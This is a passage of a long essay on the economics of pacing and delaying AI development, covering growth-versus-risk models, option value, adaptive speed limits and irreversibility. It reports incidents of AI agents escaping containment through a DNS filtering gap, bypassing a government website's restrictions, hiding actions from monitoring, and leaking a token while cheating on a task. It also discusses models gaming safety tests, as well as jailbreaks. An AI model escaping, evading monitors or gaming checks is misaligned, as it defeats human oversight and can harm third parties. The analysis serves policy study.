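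The argument works only if technology eventually reaches a safe stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect one, even if every new technology is dangerous when uncontrolled. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption, as in Jones's models, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard then rises at first and later falls. In their model, this saves humanity in the long run only if risk aversion is above 1. At 1 or below, people never give up enough consumption, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

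The same risk aversion that makes Jones's planner avoid dangerous AI therefore makes growth in general safer here. The two results are compatible because people who dislike risk should want the wealth that pays for safety, but not if it comes from a technology that is likely to kill them first.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world where the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year today and the chance of long-run survival is 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years of ordinary growth raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. AI that made this jump possible would improve humanity's chances only if its own extinction risk were below about 1.1 percent, and many estimates of that risk are higher.

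The abstract of their December 2025 version says that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". This claim is about technology in general, and several of the conditions it depends on might not hold for AI.

The first is that safety must speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger rises with technology but protective policies and tools improve only with time. If technology advances slowly enough, the total danger stays finite and humanity may survive, but if it advances too quickly, danger accumulates without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. AI might be like this if courts, inspectors and international agreements took the same time to develop no matter how fast the models improved.

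A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that hurrying no longer reduces the overall risk of extinction if the danger peaks high enough. In the original model it still does, because people also spend less time at the peak. Hurrying could fail to reduce the risk if waiting would have lowered the peak, as supporters of a slower pace expect safety research to do.

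The model also assumes a planner who adjusts safety policy immediately for everyone. AI companies in a race spend less on safety than they would if they all had to spend more, and Chevalier's asteroid example suggests that governments might not make up the difference. Faster growth doesn't reduce the risk of extinction if nobody spends the new wealth on safety.

Finally, much of the danger from AI may be step risk, which hurrying doesn't reduce and may increase. Growth can then be too fast, according to a passage from the December 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), but the safest rate is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger. A temporary slowdown in AI is consistent with that result, especially if the rest of the economy keeps growing.

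### If AI gets safer while people wait

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until it is safer, but his models don't include that choice. The planner cannot use his second model to determine whether now is the best time, and Bostrom's comparison of launching now with never launching has the same limitation.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent, risk aversion is 2, and AI would bring 10 percent growth and halve mortality. The risk is below Jones's limit of 29 percent, so AI passes the test. But if the risk falls by 10 percent a year and waiting is possible, the best time to adopt AI is about 14 years later, when the risk has fallen to about 5 percent. Without the medical benefit, the limit is 4.9 percent. A risk of 4 percent would pass, but it would still be better to wait about 11 years, until the risk has fallen to about 1.3 percent.

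The waits are long because most of the benefit would still be available after a delay, while extinction is permanent. Jones's original limits would apply only if safety research achieved nothing.

### Who gets richer

Jones's planner decides for an average American, but the best choice depends on income. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the US average would run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 percent risk. Anyone who consumes more than 1.57 times the average would never run it. Under this formula, the poor have the most reason to accept the risk, though they have little influence over AI companies.

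All of them would also need to share in the growth. At an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, AI is worthwhile for someone with average consumption only if their own consumption grows by more than 6 percent a year. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year but most people's consumption grew by only 3 percent, most people should refuse AI, even though average growth would be above 6 percent.

Stanford GSB, the business school where Jones teaches, raised the question of whose interests will guide AI. With a risk aversion of 2, a founder who consumes 100 times the average should accept a yearly extinction risk of only about 0.014 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth. Founders who accept much more risk must be less risk-averse than this, think the danger is smaller, or want something other than consumption, such as a longer life or a place in history.

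### Growth is not the same as AI progress

In Jones's first model, a single choice determines both economic growth and extinction risk. In practice, growth comes largely from firms adopting existing AI, while much of the extinction risk comes from building more capable AI. Slowing the development of more capable AI therefore need not slow economic growth to the same degree.

Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to annual growth and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk is 10, which is above today's value of life, so under Jones's rule development should continue. But suppose that adopting existing AI accounts for 8 points of the growth and 0.2 points of the risk, while advancing the frontier accounts for 2 points of the growth and 0.8 points of the risk. The ratio is then 40 for adoption but only 2.5 for frontier progress, which is below the value of life.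 Under the same rule, adoption should continue and frontier development should stop.

Frontier progress is worth more than the growth it adds in its first year, because firms would eventually run out of new uses for existing AI. But to pass the test in this example, it would have to add more than 4.8 points of growth, over twice what it adds at first.

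## When waiting pays because it teaches

The models so far assume that people know how dangerous AI is and how quickly it is getting safer, but nobody does. Waiting can therefore be useful even if it doesn't make an AI safer, because it gives people time to find out whether the AI is dangerous before they commit themselves.

### A higher bar for irreversible choices

Option value is economists' term for the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for environmental decisions, such as whether to build on wilderness. People who preserve the land can still build on it later, but once they build, they cannot get the wilderness back. If they may later learn more about what the land is worth, a small expected profit is not enough to justify building now, even if they don't mind risk. Claude Henry made the same point that year.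 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied the idea to firms. A firm that makes an irreversible investment gives up the chance to wait, and should count that loss as a cost.

Suppose a developer has an AI system that can't be withdrawn once deployed. There is an 80 percent chance that the system is safe, in which case deploying it is worth +100, and a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case deploying it is worth −300. The expected value of deploying now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20.

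Waiting a year shrinks every payoff by a tenth, to +90 and −270. If nobody learns anything in that year, waiting is worth 72 − 54 = 18, less than the 20 from deploying now. If tests detect half of the harmful cases and the developer cancels deployment in those cases, the expected harm halves and waiting is worth 72 − 27 = 45. If tests detect all of them, waiting is worth 72. Assuming the tests never raise a false alarm, waiting is better than deploying now once they detect more than about 4 percent of harmful cases.

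A costlier wait has to teach more. Deploying now is still worth 20 in this table:

| Harmful cases detected | Value if waiting costs 10% | Value if waiting costs 30% | Value if waiting costs 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| 10% | 23 | 18 | 10 |
| 25% | 32 | 25 | 14 |
| 50% | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| 100% | 72 | 56 | 32 |

The 4 percent figure also assumes that a year's delay makes both the harm and the benefit count for less. If only the benefit shrinks, the tests must detect more than 13 percent of harmful cases for waiting to be better. If the tests detect half of the harmful cases and the loss from waiting is 10 percent, waiting is still better as long as the tests wrongly stop fewer than about 35 percent of safe systems.

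A developer that can wait should require a system to look safer before deploying it immediately. If the only choice were now or never, the developer should deploy whenever the probability of harm was below 25 percent. If waiting a year reduces the value of deployment by a tenth and lets the developer run tests that detect half of harmful systems, it should deploy immediately only when that probability is below about 6 percent. Between 6 and 40 percent, it should wait and test. Above 40 percent, even a system that passed the tests would be too risky to deploy.

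Deploying now becomes the better choice if the developer can withdraw a harmful system quickly. If withdrawal limited the loss to 30, deploying now would be worth 80 − 6 = 74, more than waiting would be worth even with perfect tests. The case for waiting therefore depends on which steps in AI development are irreversible.

### Slow adoption while harms come to light

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will happen.

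A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. Let Q be output with the new technology, as a multiple of output with the old. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

Q − 1 > μλη × [1/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)Q/(ρ − g₁)].

Here μ is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds up a stuck sector's losses, which are the old technology's output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

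In their example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive, and half the sectors that have switched would be stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

| Growth of the new technology (old: 2%) | Safest sectors switch | All sectors have switched |
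|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | after about 18 years | after about 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | after about 9 years | after about 59 years |

The faster technology takes longer to spread everywhere because damage grows with the technology's power. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a yearly loss that starts at $1 is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6 percent a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. A short delay sacrifices little compared with such a long and prosperous future. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output should instead switch sooner when the technology grows faster.

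These long delays also depend on the new technology being no better than the old one at first, so that almost nothing is lost by waiting in the early years. If it started out 50 percent better and then grew by 2.6 percent a year, the safest 12 percent of sectors would switch at once under the condition above, and the last ones after about 29 years. Many firms already get more than that from AI in some tasks, so the example supports starting with the safest uses more than it supports waiting 18 years.

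Without regulation, firms would adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from AI-made disinformation while democracy suffers. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow adoption but could not correct the order. They show that barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting AI until a set date, while leaving the rest free, can improve on having no regulation.

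### When using AI is what teaches

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can often recognise a possible misuse before a technology is widespread. The economist Joshua Gans thinks their result depends on this assumption. His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) compares "lab learning", which needs only time, with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use AI.

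Gans's model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of its possible uses that people have adopted, so with no adoption they learn nothing.

Suppose the payoffs from the opening example, +100 or −300, arrive in each of two periods, with the second counting for a tenth less. If people can abandon AI after the first period, a trial is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below about 39 percent, compared with 25 percent if they could learn nothing. The trial can be worthwhile even with an expected loss in the first period, because people will continue into the second only if AI proves beneficial.

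If adoption is irreversible, the best choice is a partial trial. At a 20 percent probability of harm, people should adopt about 69 percent of the possible uses in the first period. (The formula printed in Gans's draft gives 94 percent, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs in his model.) At 26 percent, they should adopt just under half, but none if they can't learn from the trial.

The possibility of learning changes the best speed of adoption as follows:

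| Situation | Using AI teaches | Time alone teaches |
|---|---|---|
| People can reverse adoption | Faster | No change |
| Irreversible, and worthwhile on present evidence | Slower | Slower |
| Irreversible, and not worthwhile on present evidence | Faster, unless harm is too likely | No change |

Gans is mainly concerned about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the argument fits these harms well. Laboratory tests cannot show how millions of students will change their habits once they have AI, and a government that sees trouble in a few schools can still act.

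The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. People learn about a danger from a trial only if the danger appears at small scale and they survive it. An AI that would seize power only when it could succeed might cause no trouble in a trial. At the frontier, "doing" means building a more capable model, which may itself be the dangerous step.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People can learn from both time and use, and the two can interact, as when a side effect appears only after people have used a product for years. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, allows for this in a model where a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society, either because it bears less of the harm or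 because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains.

They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the point it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company is free to choose any level up to the cap. As evidence comes in, the regulator either raises the cap or leaves it unchanged.

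Suppose that in the opening example a year of testing would detect half of the harmful cases. The cap would be zero in the first year, then rise to full deployment if the tests found no harm and stay at zero if they did. The expected value of this policy is 45. A company that privately learned its system was harmful would also hold back, because it would suffer some of the harm, and this would raise the expected value for society above 45.

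Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the company knows and however great its appetite for risk. This is because the company is more eager than society, so society should be glad if the company chooses to go slower than the cap. They also prove that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, the cap is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. By contrast, bad news during a pause with a fixed end date may give the regulator a reason to extend it.

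The guarantee is modest because it covers only what the regulator could achieve alone. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, the cap will be too high. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out competition between rivals. And the regulator must be able to measure how far the company has scaled up, but the measures of AI progress give only a rough estimate.

### A policy instead of a date

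Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about launching superintelligence. In his earlier models, the launch date is set in advance. In his safety-testing model, developers have built AGI but don't know how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, with each value equally likely.

Safety work then lowers the risk on the schedule described earlier, quickly at first and slowly later. Each time the risk has fallen by another 20 percent, the developers run a test. A system with a 30 percent risk fails the test 30 percent of the time. The first test would come after about two months, the second after seven and the third after about 20.

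The average risk starts at 50 percent. Updating it after each test gives these estimates:

| Time | Without tests | If every test passed | If every test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| After the second test | 32% | 13% | 56% |

After seven months and the same amount of safety work, the estimated risk could be 13 percent or 56 percent, so no single launch date suits both cases. The best policy bases the decision on test results, launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing safety work if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing always improves the expected outcome, sometimes because it allows an earlier launch. The expected wait is usually short, but longer for systems that start out more dangerous.

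These tests can tell a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. The AI also can't game them, as it might a real test. If a dangerous AI could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, passing would be much weaker evidence that it was safe. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision about whether to launch.

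### What people would do with extra time

A delay adds little safety unless people learn from it or use it to make AI safer. Amodei raises this objection to the pause proposed in 2023, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" By contrast, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Koh and Sanguanmoo also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 proposal was premature, because people learned a great deal from continued scaling and it caused no significant harm.

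A good outcome is only weak evidence that the decision was right, though. In the opening example, deploying immediately turns out well 80 percent of the time, even when waiting would have been the better choice. Similarly, the risk taken in 2023 may have been a bad one even though nothing terrible happened afterward.

Some preparation also doesn't require advanced models. The essay *We're not ready* argues that protecting people from AI risks would require information security that could take years to build, as well as scientific breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. Even decades might not be enough. Training inspectors and writing laws also take time, as does the public debate that Amodei himself wants.

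Once work of this kind has started, it benefits from a delay at any date. Suppose it takes five years to secure the data centres and dangerous AI is four years away. A one-year delay makes up the difference whether it comes in the first year or the last. Research on advanced models, however, benefits only from a delay after those models exist. A late delay therefore helps with both, which favours starting the slow preparations early and saving the delay for later. Bostrom also argues against pausing too soon because people might conclude the pause was pointless and refuse to do it again. The main argument for an early delay is that a late one might never happen.

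People also disagree about how much safety research needs advanced models. In the comments on the post *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader called the claim that researchers need larger models "suspect". The answer probably depends on the problem. Researchers can use small neural networks to develop inspection methods, but to find out whether an AI will deceive its evaluators, they need one capable of deception.

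AI may soon do much of this safety research itself. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that AI systems would still need time to finish the work before the next, more dangerous system arrives. Each month of delay would also become more valuable, because if AI made safety research ten times as fast, one month would allow as much work as ten months do today.

### How fast safety research lowers the risk

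Bostrom's rates of safety progress are assumptions, because nobody has measured the real rate. Amodei and Lifland also rely on judgement when they disagree about whether an extra year or two would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Researchers cannot directly measure how much their work reduces the risk of catastrophe, because they cannot observe repeated catastrophes and count how many it prevented. They can measure how often models cheat, deceive or evade monitoring in tests, and whether a new method makes this rarer. But a method that halves cheating in tests may not halve the risk of catastrophe. It could even teach a model to hide its cheating, which would improve the test results and increase the danger.

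The length of a reasonable delay depends heavily on the missing number, the rate at which research reduces risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and people want to reduce it to 1 percent. If research halves the risk every year, this takes a little over four years. If research cuts it by a tenth each year, it takes about 28. After a two-year delay, the risk would be 5 percent in the first case and 16 percent in the second.

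A short delay could provide some evidence about how fast safety research progresses. Before it began, researchers could write down which problems they expected to solve in six months, and outside evaluators could later check how many they had solved. The right response to a disappointing result depends on whose lives count. In the earlier models with a 50 percent starting risk, if safety progress is very slow, people who count only those already alive should stop waiting, while people who also count future generations should wait for more than a century.

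## Which steps in AI development can be undone

Waiting is most valuable before a step that nobody can undo. In AI development, stopping an activity is usually easy, but repairing the harm it has already caused is often much harder. For example, a company can switch off a model in minutes, but that doesn't recover data the model has already leaked.

| Step | Who could undo it | How quickly | Cost of undoing it | What remains |
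|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | Nobody | Never | Does not apply | Every reader can use it |
| Training a model | The developer | Minutes to delete it, months to train another | Compute and time already spent | What researchers learned, and any stolen copies |
| Using it inside the company | The developer | Seconds to hours | Staff work more slowly | The code it wrote, and anything it did against instructions |
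| Letting it do AI research | The developer, by returning to an earlier model | As long as the work since then took | Every model built since | Methods it discovered, and flaws nobody has noticed |
| Offering it as an online service | The developer or a government | Hours | Lost income and stranded customers | Whatever users made with it |
| Releasing its weights | Nobody | Never | Does not apply | Every downloaded copy |
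| Building institutions and livelihoods around it | Governments, firms and workers together | Years to decades | Rehiring, retraining and rebuilding | Lost skills and lost careers |

### Methods and trained models

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google could not take the idea back after that, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later.

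A developer that keeps a method secret can decide later whether to release it, but only until someone else finds it. OpenAI did not reveal how it had trained o1, the reasoning model it introduced in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar abilities and published its method.

A developer can undo training by deleting the model, as long as no one else has a copy. OpenAI gave up on a model in September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes a research model that was supposed to have no internet access. On 20 September, while working on a research question, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training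 on 1 October, but not for this model, and planned a fresh run with more alignment work instead.

OpenAI lost the compute it had spent on the model but kept what it had learned from the failure. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The agents also led the company to a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that would have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

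### How fast a company can stop a model

The September incident also showed how a shutdown can fail. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It covers all OpenAI research in which models produce output, and it stops that output if the system itself fails. If the system had been in place in September and worked as described, and somebody had ordered a stop when they acknowledged the alert, the episode would have lasted about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of the 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the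 problem.

Noticing a problem can take far longer than that. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published.

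Some of the effects also outlast the shutdown. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg. One internal model published a researcher's GitHub token, a kind of password, while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. A company can cancel a token quickly, but it cannot retrieve anything a stranger has already used the token to copy. The known harm has been modest so far, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent in Australia reached individual patient records.

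### When AI helps to build the next AI

Programmers can read ordinary software written by an AI model and replace the bad parts. But if the model helps to train another model, its influence ends up in billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would read code.

In an example from the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, although its training data contained no reference to owls. This happened only when both models had started from the same base model, a condition that a company may well meet when it uses one version of a model to train the next.

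Suppose a company builds a new model every three months, each with the help of the one before, and after a year finds a serious flaw in the first. To be sure of removing the flaw's influence, it would have to discard that model and all its successors, return to the last model it trusted, and redo the work since. A company in a race would be tempted to patch the newest model instead, without being sure that the patch had worked.

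Letting a model do AI research becomes harder to undo with each generation of models, so a good time to wait is just before a model starts this work. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would fall at that point.

### A public model withdrawn in under five hours

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and covered even the company's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

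Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a program that tested Fable 5 about once a minute. The program lost access at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access began to return the next day.

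The models had been out for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on them. Anthropic's older models kept running, and the error message in Willison's log included an instruction to switch to one of them. The German broadcaster DW said the order could be a major setback for Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, but the company went public in November.

Restoring access did not put everything back as it had been. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks attempts to exploit them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig sees the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

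Withdrawing a model makes a dangerous ability unavailable only if no other available model has it, so it is unclear how much danger this withdrawal removed. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbroken model found a few minor security flaws that were already known, and Anthropic says other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government's letter gave no details. But if Anthropic was right, attackers could have used another company's model the same evening.

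### Released weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, and an order to the developer would not stop them.

Even a limited release can become a full one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and copies kept circulating even though Meta asked websites to remove them. Theft or an AI copying itself to computers outside the company would have the same result. The early steps in the table can therefore be undone only while the developer keeps the model secure.

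Developers cannot repair a released model either, because users can keep using the old version. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

Some people want open weights because nobody can take them back. A hospital running such a model on its own machines would not have lost it on 12 June. This protects users against a company or government that misuses its power to shut models off, and it is a good reason to release the weights of models that do little harm. But if the weights of a dangerous model are released, criminals can keep using it too.

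The added danger of releasing a model's weights also depends on what people can already download. If the weights of an equally capable model are public, one more release changes little. The first release at a new level of dangerous ability deserves the most caution. A developer could offer that model as an online service for several months, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to release the weights.

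### Habits, skills and the Collingridge dilemma

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had come to think of the older model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026, when by its own count 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. GPT-4o was technically as easy to switch off as Fable 5, but it was harder to withdraw because by August 2025 people had been using it for 15 months.

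David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, people and industries have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

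Skills can fade quickly once people depend on a technology. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics adopted AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of those done without AI. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline. If the AI was responsible, switching it off would leave patients worse off, at least for a while, than if the clinics had never adopted it.

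Collingridge's dilemma has exceptions. People foresaw some of AI's dangers, and societies have removed deeply entrenched technologies. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. But the phase-out took almost a century, and much of the lead is still in the soil.

Collingridge concluded that people who don't know a technology's effects should choose versions they can easily correct, and then look hard for mistakes. For AI, this could mean keeping older models available and having staff regularly practise working without AI. A delay at a single moment would help less, because dependence builds up gradually, one customer or one unfilled job at a time, and no single step makes it irreversible.

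### Lock-in

Changes far larger than the loss of a skill could become permanent. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes value lock-in, where one set of values stays in control for an extremely long time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction.

Past tyrannies ended partly because rulers died, successors wanted different things, and soldiers and officials sometimes refused orders. Advanced AI could remove these weaknesses. A ruler could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems given a fixed set of goals. These systems would not age, and the ruler could copy them exactly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that digital error correction could preserve such goals for millions of years or longer.

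Nobody knows whether a regime like that would be so stable. It might meet a rival or a disaster it had not planned for, or interpret its own goals in unexpected ways. But trying it to find out would not be safe. A step that gives power to an AI system, a company or a government therefore needs more caution than any step in the table if nobody could later challenge that power.

Attempts to control AI could also be hard to undo. An international body strong enough to hold every country to a slow pace might be strong enough to stay in power after it was no longer needed. MacAskill notes the paradox that people may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a worse kind of lock-in.

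### Is delay always the reversible choice?

People who favour waiting often say that society can always speed up later. OpenAI's actions in August 2026 support this. It paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

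By 11 September Astra was on the market. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for it had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. A company with customers waiting has a strong reason to end a pause, perhaps too early.

A society can reverse a decision to delay superintelligence, but it can't undo the harm the delay has already caused. If superintelligence would have cured the diseases people die of during the delay, those deaths are a terrible and permanent loss. Still, a society that realizes after a month that waiting was a mistake can change course, whereas it may not be able to after launching superintelligence.

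Delay may also let a rival take the lead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult. A company can often regain the lead, but perhaps not if the rival has used the time to begin recursive self-improvement.

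Some restrictions are hard to lift. Those on heritable gene editing, for example, never ended. The June controls lasted only 18 days. Anthropic badly wanted them lifted and could point to the safeguards it had added. A restriction could last much longer if its supporters never said what would satisfy them, or if the people it harms don't know what they are missing.

Ending a pause may not return AI to its earlier path. If the compute available to developers keeps doubling every six months during a one-year pause, the first training run afterward could use four times as much compute as the last run before the pause. That would be a bigger and possibly more dangerous step than developers would have taken without the pause. They could avoid it by increasing compute in stages.

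Delaying superintelligence is usually easier to reverse than launching it, but delay has drawbacks and becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. This favours short delays with a stated purpose, at the points where they prevent the most permanent damage.

### Slower before some steps, faster between them

Suppose a developer has six steps ahead and can wait at most 12 months in total. Each step has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw, and each month of testing finds and fixes a fifth of the flaws that remain. A flaw does 5 units of damage in each of the four steps that the developer can reverse, and 100 in each of the two that it can't.

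If the developer waits two months before every step, 64 percent of the flaws remain, and the expected damage is 0.1 × 0.64 × (4 × 5 + 2 × 100), or 14.1. If it instead waits six months before each irreversible step and doesn't wait before the others, 26 percent of the flaws in the irreversible steps remain, and the expected damage falls to 0.1 × (4 × 5 + 0.26 × 2 × 100), or 7.2. The total delay is the same, but the expected damage is about half as great.

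The advantage of concentrating the waiting before irreversible steps depends on knowing which steps those are. If one of the four supposedly reversible steps turns out to be irreversible, the expected damage is 16.7 when the developer concentrates its waiting and 20.2 when it spreads the waiting evenly. If two turn out to be irreversible, the plans are equally good. A developer that is unsure whether it could reverse a step should test for a while before that step too.

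AI companies already take different precautions at different steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for release to customers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" level, but requires them during development only if the model reaches the higher "Critical" level.

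The incidents of 2026 suggest that the lower threshold should also apply earlier. The September model reached the outside world during training, so a check before release would have come months too late. Developers should have to show that their containment works before they train a model that might be able to escape it, and pause again before letting the model do AI research or releasing its weights. Between those points, they could update an online service as often as they liked, provided they could notice a problem quickly and return to the previous version.

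## Recombinant DNA: the pause of 1974 and the rules that followed

Biologists slowed their own field in a similar way in the 1970s. They stopped two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, continued the rest, and then restarted the stopped work at different speeds, depending on how dangerous it looked. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

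### From a phone call to a worldwide halt

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene if they escaped and settled in people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he could not rule it out and postponed the experiment.

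Within two years the technique had become much easier. Researchers had found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and colleagues had used the enzyme to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, during most of the dispute that followed.

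On the last morning of the conference, the scientists still there voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Its chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They suggested that the Academy set up a committee, but did not ask anyone to stop work.

Berg chaired the committee, and in July 1974 it went further. In what became known as the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

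- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have it
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

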